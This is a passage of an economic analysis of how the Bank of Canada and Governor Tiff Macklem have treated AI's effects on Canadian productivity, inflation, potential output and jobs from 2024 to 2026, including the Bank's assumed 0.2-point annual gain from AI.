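In October 2024, Macklem set out what he thinks Canada should do, first at a conference held by *The Logic* and then before committees of both houses of Parliament. His advice is about productivity as a whole, and only part of it has much to do with AI.

Macklem started with what he called "own goals", obstacles that Canadians have created for themselves. In *Obsolete, obstructive policies are ‘own goals’ in productivity battle, says Tiff Macklem*, Reevely (2024) quotes him as saying, "We caused these problems, we can un-cause them." Provinces have separate qualifications for doctors, lawyers and electricians, among others, and different rules for the same kinds of business. Employers and regulators are slow to recognise immigrants' credentials. Investors wait too long for approvals. Macklem told the Senate Committee on Banking, Commerce and the Economy (2024) that foreign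 investors often praised Canada but then said they had invested elsewhere, and that Canadian companies were telling him the same.

Trade barriers inside Canada could hold back AI adoption by keeping companies small. A custom AI system that costs $1 million equals 10% of annual sales for a company that sells $10 million, but only 1% for one that sells $100 million. Faster approvals would make it easier to build data centres and the power lines to supply them. Recognising foreign-trained doctors' qualifications would also raise productivity, but this has almost nothing to do with AI. When an MP asked Macklem to compare Canada with the European Union, he described the remaining differences between provinces as small, so removing them is unlikely to close a large gap with the United States.

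His other main concern was scale. He told the House committee that Canada had become much better at creating start-ups over 15 years but still struggled to turn them into large, globally successful companies. Scale matters especially in software, where developing a product costs about the same whether a thousand customers buy it or a million. BDC's new programmes, which McIntyre described, are meant to help small businesses test Canadian AI tools and to help the suppliers of those tools gain customers.

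Macklem also thought Canadian firms could join the supply chain for American companies, which were spending heavily on computing, data centres and electricity. This is a reasonable idea, and it doesn't require Canada to produce a company like OpenAI. But he suggested it before the tariffs of 2025, and selling equipment to American data centres has become riskier since. Joining the supply chain would also do little for the productivity of Canadian firms outside it.

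Macklem avoids judging particular measures when politicians ask about them. In October 2024 he declined to judge the capital gains tax or Bill C-69, a federal law on the review of large projects, and he would not name individual regulations that discourage investment. He was willing to discuss the carbon tax. When Morantz accused him of inconsistency, he explained that the carbon tax directly affects inflation, which is his responsibility.

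In November 2025 the MP Ryan Turnbull asked Macklem about the "productivity superdeduction", a set of tax breaks in the new federal budget that let companies write off equipment and research costs faster. Macklem again declined to comment on specific provisions, but according to openparliament.ca he added that "if you lower the cost of investment, you would expect to see more investment". By the same reasoning, a tax that raises the cost of investment should reduce it, which is roughly what Morantz had tried to get him to say a year earlier.

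### Is low adoption the cause?

Slow adoption of AI can't explain how Canada fell behind. The productivity gap with the United States had been widening for decades by 2022, when only about 3% of Canadian businesses used AI, according to Alexopoulos's figures. Adoption alone wouldn't close the gap either. If every Canadian firm that doesn't yet use AI adopted it and became 5.5% more productive, the smaller of the German study's two main estimates, Canada's average productivity would rise by about 4.4%, taking it from 71% to 74% of the American level. With the 15% gain from the call-centre study, it would reach about 80%. Both calculations assume that firms are all the same size and that American productivity doesn't change.

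The argument is more plausible if it covers technology in general. Hemmadi wrote that Canadian businesses have long been slow to adopt new technology, including robots, and that experts blame this for some of the weakness in productivity. Slow adoption of AI would then be the latest example. But this doesn't explain why businesses are slow to adopt technology, and small firms, weak competition or low investment could each cause both slow adoption and low productivity.

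MPAMag's *Bank of Canada warns AI boom could leave smaller firms behind* quotes Rogers as saying that gains confined to big firms "aren't likely to translate to gains across the economy". In 2023, 98% of Canadian companies were small and only 0.3% were large, but the large ones employed more than a third of workers. She somewhat overstates the problem, because a 10% gain at the large firms alone would raise national productivity by more than 3%.

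Statistics Canada's figures don't fit the small-firm explanation very well either. In 2026, 27.8% of businesses with 100 or more employees used AI, but so did 19.9% of those with one to four, which is slightly above the average for all firms. The businesses in between must have used it least. A quarter of businesses between three and ten years old used AI, compared with 15% of those more than 20. This is consistent with Macklem's remark to the Senate that the United States has more dynamism and creates more new companies. But if 10% of all businesses moved from the oldest group to the three-to-ten-year group and adopted AI at its rate, the national share would rise by only one percentage point.

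Cost does not seem to be the main obstacle to trying AI. Only 10.6% of businesses named it as a barrier and 13.4% named cybersecurity or privacy, while 40% thought AI irrelevant. Some of that 40% are surely right, since a business such as a roofing company may have little use for AI. Others may not have looked into it, and the survey can't show how many belong in each group. A firm has less reason to find out what AI could do when its rivals aren't cutting their prices. Rogers told the Senate committee that the Bank was working with the competition commissioner on research.

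AI adoption also tripled in two years in which business investment hardly grew, so firms evidently don't need an investment boom to start using it. An AI subscription costs much less than a robot. But Global News' *‘Not a magic wand’* reported in December 2026 that a survey by the consulting firm Deloitte found just 23% of Canadian businesses using AI had seen their costs fall. Firms can benefit in other ways, such as by serving more customers with the same staff, but the "lower-risk things" Macklem described should lower costs.

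Economists who stress investment have an explanation for these modest results. In *From Hype to Output*, a paper for the C.D. Howe Institute, a Canadian think tank, Wyonch (2026) argues that a general-purpose technology usually brings small gains at first, while firms experiment and invest in data, skills and new ways of organising work. She notes that Canadians are among the world's most frequent users of generative AI, but that business adoption is uneven and fairly limited. If she is right, Canada's problem has more to do with how employers support the use of AI than with people's willingness to use it.

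Among businesses using AI in 2026, 68% of those with at least 100 employees had trained existing staff to use it, compared with 24% of those with fewer than five. Very small businesses may not need formal courses. These surveys don't track the same firms' output before and after they adopt AI, so they can't show whether training made firms more productive or whether better-run firms were simply more likely both to train staff and to become more productive.

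## From hope to forecast: AI in the Bank of Canada's outlook

Until the spring of 2026, the Bank of Canada treated AI as a possible source of error in its forecast. In April 2026, it included AI in the forecast itself, assuming that it would add 0.2 percentage points to annual growth in potential output. The assumed gain is small, but its timing also matters for monetary policy. If the Bank expects extra capacity in 2027 and it doesn't arrive until 2032, interest rates may be too low in the years between.

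### Demand before supply

In his September 2024 speech, Macklem said that AI should ease inflation in the long run by raising productivity, but could increase it first. Companies were investing heavily in AI and hiring skilled people to build it, new data centres needed large amounts of electricity, and rising share prices encouraged people to spend. All of this adds to demand immediately, while supply grows only once businesses learn to produce more with the technology.

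While a data centre is under construction, its owner competes with other builders for electricians, steel and power equipment, and the workers spend their wages. The data centre produces nothing until it opens, and the companies that rent its computers may need several more years to benefit much from them. The project has little effect on prices if the economy has plenty of idle workers and equipment to put to use, but otherwise it pushes prices up.

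The argument fits the United States better than Canada, where business investment added nothing to growth in 2025. In April 2026 Macklem estimated that Canadian output was about 1% below capacity. Inflation rose that spring, but he told MPs that the cause was "very clearly" the war in Iran and the price of oil, not an overheating economy. AI has not noticeably added to Canadian inflation so far, although the American boom could still affect Canadians through the price of computing equipment or the value of their investments.

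Macklem also thought AI might change how companies set prices. Firms that rely heavily on digital technology already change their prices more often than others. If more firms do the same, inflation will respond sooner to strong or weak demand. Economists call this a steeper Phillips curve, the curve that relates inflation to spare capacity. He was less sure about AI's effect on competition, since AI start-ups could undercut established companies, or a few dominant firms could end up charging more.

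### "Too early" in February 2026

Macklem was still undecided a year later. At a press conference on 29 October 2025, he said AI could do for commerce and living standards what computers and the internet had done, but could also eliminate many existing jobs, as Escoto (2025) reported in *Bank of Canada governor says AI could be both good and bad*. He thought AI was spreading faster than earlier technologies of this kind. In its forecast that day, the Bank of Canada (2025) called the effect of AI adoption on the Canadian economy "unclear" and expected it to unfold over many years.

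In the February 2026 speech, Macklem named AI, American protectionism and slower population growth as the three causes of structural change, a lasting change in what and how much the economy can produce. He said it was "too early to see significant AI impacts on productivity or employment in Canada", but he expected AI to raise productivity eventually.

### What the Bank assumed in April 2026

The Bank reviews its estimate of potential output once a year, in the April *Monetary Policy Report*. The 2026 review came out on 29 April, less than three months after the February speech. According to a rough transcript by the news service MNI (2026), Macklem told reporters that the Bank had "built in a modest increase from AI". Asked whether AI was affecting interest rates, he said it was not having a big effect on that day's decision.

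On 4 May 2026, before the House of Commons Standing Committee on Finance (2026), the MP Jean-Denis Garon asked Macklem about the longer outlook. Macklem gave three reasons for the revision (openparliament.ca). Slower population growth means fewer new workers. Companies that have to replace American customers lose productivity while they look for new markets, though he expected them to benefit later. More businesses were also using AI, which should raise productivity. He had begun to say how much stronger productivity would be when the chair said time was up.

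The numbers are in *Potential output and the nominal neutral rate of interest* (Bank of Canada, 2026), an appendix to the April report. *Potential output in Canada*, a paper by eight of the Bank's economists (Chernoff, Houle and colleagues, 2026), also gives the numbers and extends the forecast to 2029.

| Growth (%) | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Potential output, April 2025 estimate | 1.8 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.7 | – |
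| Potential output, April 2026 estimate | 2.3 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| of which labour | 1.3 | −0.3 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| of which labour productivity | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The Bank lowered its forecast of potential growth slightly even though it had added a boost from AI. Without AI, the forecast for 2026 would be about 1.0%. AI accounts for only about a seventh of the productivity growth the Bank expects. Most of the rest comes from growth in capital per worker, which rises when investment recovers and the workforce stops growing.

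Revisions to old data affected the Bank's estimate of potential output more than AI did. The Bank raised its estimate of the level in 2025 by 1.4%, mainly because Statistics Canada had found that GDP and the stock of buildings and equipment were larger than it had thought. At 0.2 percentage points a year, AI would take seven years to add as much.

### Where the 0.2 comes from

Chernoff and his co-authors used Acemoglu's formula, the one behind the most pessimistic forecast that Macklem had cited in 2024, and changed two of its four inputs:

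0.29 × 0.45 × 0.27 × 0.57 ≈ 2% over ten years, or 0.2% a year

| Input | Acemoglu | Bank's base case | Bank's optimistic case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks that AI could affect | 19.9% | 29% | 29% |
| Share of those tasks where using AI pays | 23% | 45% | 60% |
| Saving in labour costs | 27% | 27% | 40% |
| Labour's share of the cost | 57% | 57% | 57% |
| Gain in TFP over ten years | 0.7% | 2.0% | 4.0% |

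The 29% is the Bank's own estimate for Canada. The 45% is less well supported. Chernoff and colleagues describe it as the middle of the range in published research, and the two studies they name use 23% and 60%. A 2% gain is worth about $900 a person, based on the $44,000 income underlying Macklem's earlier $4,000 figure.

They call their estimate conservative, partly because Canada gained less from computers than the United States did in the early 2000s. It is also conservative about the technology, because the 27% saving comes from experiments with tools that were already old by 2026, although they write that the calculation reflects current AI and leaves out future advances. With the 64% saving implied by *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, the same formula gives almost 5% over ten years.

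It is less cautious about timing. The economists spread the gain evenly over the decade, whereas earlier general-purpose technologies took years to have much effect. Macklem told reporters that AI's contribution "builds over time". A gain of 0.1% a year for five years and 0.3% a year for the next five would also total 2%, but the Bank would have overestimated the gain in the early years, the years that matter for setting interest rates now.

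The change in April was also based on evidence of wider AI use rather than higher output. Chernoff and his co-authors pointed to surveys showing that more firms and workers were using AI, and took this as a sign that the gain they had listed as a possibility in 2025 was "starting to materialize". They also cited research by Bank colleagues that found only subdued gains across advanced economies so far. Canadian business productivity was falling in early 2026. The forecast doesn't contradict Macklem's February remarks, because it is an assumption about the effects of wider AI use.

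### Alexopoulos's update

On 13 May, two weeks after the report, Alexopoulos gave the Bank's fullest account of AI since Macklem's 2024 speech. She said the Bank was starting to see evidence of small productivity gains and was already including "limited gains" in its projections. But AI use remained concentrated in a few sectors, so significant gains would probably take time to appear in national data.

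She said that if AI became a general-purpose technology, it would bring a large structural change and the Bank would have to adapt. She expected the Bank's forecasts to change as new information came in.

The Insurance Journal's *Bank of Canada Sees AI as Possible Boost to Country's Ailing Productivity* (2026) described her tone as optimistic. She was more upbeat than Macklem, particularly about jobs, but the forecast she was defending is modest.

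The Bank's July report showed slightly more slack in the economy. CTV News reported that GDP was roughly unchanged between the first quarters of 2025 and 2026, then rebounded in the spring. According to Newsquawk's *BoC MPR*, the Bank estimated that second-quarter output was between 0.5% and 1.5% below potential. The Bank is due to review its AI estimate in full again in April 2027, as part of its next annual review.

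### If the estimate is wrong

Suppose the Bank believes potential output is growing 1.5% a year when the true rate is 1.2%. The economy starts in balance, and the Bank sets interest rates so that demand grows at the rate it believes is sustainable. After three years, demand is 4.6% higher and capacity only 3.6% higher, so demand is about 0.9% above capacity. Each year's error of 0.3 points is too small to notice. The Bank would probably see inflation rising before the three years were up, but by then it would have to raise rates to slow spending it had encouraged.

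The opposite mistake is also harmful. If potential output grows 1.5% a year but the Bank thinks it grows 1.2%, it will mistake healthy growth for overheating and keep interest rates too high. After three years, the country produces about 0.9% less than it could, and some people are needlessly out of work. This error is harder to detect because low inflation can look like successful policy.

The AI assumption alone could not produce an error as large as the one in the example. If AI adds nothing, the Bank will have overestimated capacity by 0.6% after three years, which is less than the one-point range of its July 2026 estimate of the output gap. Population and tariffs add further uncertainty, and the staff's combined range for potential growth in 2027 is 0.8% to 1.8%.

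The staff paper seems to understate the risk that AI will disappoint. Its optimistic case adds 0.2 points a year to growth, while its pessimistic case subtracts only 0.1. The pessimistic case includes only the effect of workers losing their jobs and struggling to find others, not the possibility that AI saves less than expected. Acemoglu's inputs alone would reduce growth by about 0.13 points a year, before counting the effect of lost jobs.

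A larger gain from AI would not necessarily mean lower interest rates, either. The Bank estimates a neutral rate, the policy rate that would keep output at potential and inflation at 2% once temporary shocks have passed. Higher productivity makes investment more profitable, so businesses want to borrow more and the neutral rate tends to rise. In April 2026 the Bank raised its range for the US neutral rate by a quarter point, to between 2.5% and 3.5%, mainly because of AI. It left Canada's range at 2.25% to 3.25% because slower population growth offset the effects of AI and of higher American rates.

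Macklem sees little the Bank can do to bring the gain forward. He did not explain in his February speech why interest rates have so little effect on AI adoption, but simple arithmetic supports his view. For a company that borrows $1 million for an AI system, a one-point cut in interest rates saves $10,000 a year. A company that expects the system to save $300,000 a year will probably buy it anyway, and $10,000 won't persuade one that doubts the system works. Rates matter more to data centre builders, who borrow far more. Macklem also warned that stimulating demand too much when the problem is structural could delay the changes businesses need to make.

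### Whether displaced workers find productive work

Part of the gain Macklem described in 2024 depends on workers displaced by AI moving to more productive jobs. In its pessimistic case, the Bank considers what happens if some do not. Its economists found that unemployment risk was 1.2 percentage points higher in occupations more exposed to AI, which make up about 29% of the total. Multiplying the two gives an increase of about 0.3 percentage points in the long-run unemployment rate. They estimate that this would lower potential output by 0.4% by 2030, about half of what AI adds by then in the base case.

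In February 2026 Macklem gave some early evidence of trouble in the job market, mostly for young people. Entry-level jobs made up a shrinking share of vacancies, and it was getting harder to find work in occupations where AI can do more of the tasks. Long-term youth unemployment was high. He also mentioned media reports that professional services firms were hiring fewer juniors because AI could do part of their work.

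He did not blame all of this on AI. Tariffs had cut hiring in export industries, and population changes had altered the number of young people looking for work. To distinguish structural change from a normal downturn, Macklem suggested looking at where jobs are weak. A downturn hurts most sectors and occupations, so unusually large differences between them suggest structural change. But tariffs also hurt some sectors far more than others, so a better sign of AI's effect would be weak hiring in occupations exposed to AI within industries that export little.

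American data have not settled whether AI is causing the difficulties of entry-level workers. Carmichael (2026) wrote in June that Google's chief economist, Fabien Curto Millet, disagreed with Erik Brynjolfsson, one of the economists behind the call-centre study, and blamed broader economic conditions.

Alexopoulos said there was no evidence of AI replacing workers on a large scale. Almost 90% of Canadian businesses that had adopted AI reported no effect on staffing, about 6% reported a decrease and 4% an increase. These figures are shares of firms, so a bank that cuts 1,000 jobs counts the same as a shop that cuts one. They also date from 2025, when far fewer businesses used AI. She noted that workers who use AI expect it to create jobs, while those who don't use it expect losses, and took this as a sign that experience with AI makes people more optimistic. But people may equally start using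 AI because it suits their job.

At the 4 May hearing, MP Steeve Lavoie told Macklem that people in his region were talking about tens of thousands of job losses and that retraining could take a long time. Macklem answered that computers had transformed work without a significant rise in unemployment. When Lavoie said that the difference this time was the speed, Macklem agreed, according to openparliament.ca, and said another possible difference was that AI might also take over many of the new occupations. He had seen no significant increase in unemployment because of AI, even in the United States, but said, "We don't know what will happen."

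His second point matters more for productivity. Displaced workers may still reach better jobs after a few difficult years if change is only fast, but there may be fewer such jobs if AI can also do the new ones. A weak economy could worsen the first problem, the speed of change. In 2024, Macklem cited a warning by Gita Gopinath, then at the International Monetary Fund, that in past recessions most job losses from automation came in the first year and the jobs never returned.

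Population changes will also make AI's effect on productivity hard to measure. Bank staff estimate that Canadian productivity was about 6% below its pre-pandemic trend by early 2026, and that the surge in temporary residents explained about 70% of the shortfall. The workforce had grown faster than the stock of equipment, and many newcomers were in low-paid jobs. The Bank expects much of this effect to reverse by the end of 2028 as the number of temporary residents falls. If even half of it reversed over three years, productivity growth would rise by about 0.7 percentage points a year, more than three times AI's expected contribution. Politicians could easily credit AI with that increase by mistake.

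### Autumn 2026

By the autumn, Macklem's public remarks again centred on trade and energy. In *Navigating uncertainty and adapting to change*, a speech to the Halifax Partnership on 21 September, Macklem (2026) discussed how businesses and households had adapted to structural forces, and how renewed trade tensions and high energy prices were changing the risks. Three days earlier, in *The AI transformation*, an explainer for the public, the Bank of Canada (2026) had called AI's effect on output and jobs uncertain.

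On 24 November, the day of his speech to the Economic Club of Canada, Macklem gave his first interview since announcing his retirement. He discussed AI mainly as a source of stock market volatility. "It's hard to value something we've never had before", he told Carmichael (2026), in *Macklem steels the Bank of Canada for a more shock-prone world*. The Bank had warned in October 2025 that a reassessment of AI could make share prices fall sharply, damage consumer confidence in both countries and lead to a wider downturn.

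Such a fall would not prove that AI has failed to raise productivity. In February, Macklem recalled that many internet companies collapsed in 2000 even though the internet proved enormously useful. But a crash would cut demand quickly, and the Bank would have to respond long before it knew how much AI had added to supply.

Carmichael described the economy in Macklem's last months as one with weak growth and uncomfortably high inflation. Greater productive capacity would help with both, but at 0.2 points a year, AI would add only about 0.1% to capacity between the interview and his departure in June 2027.
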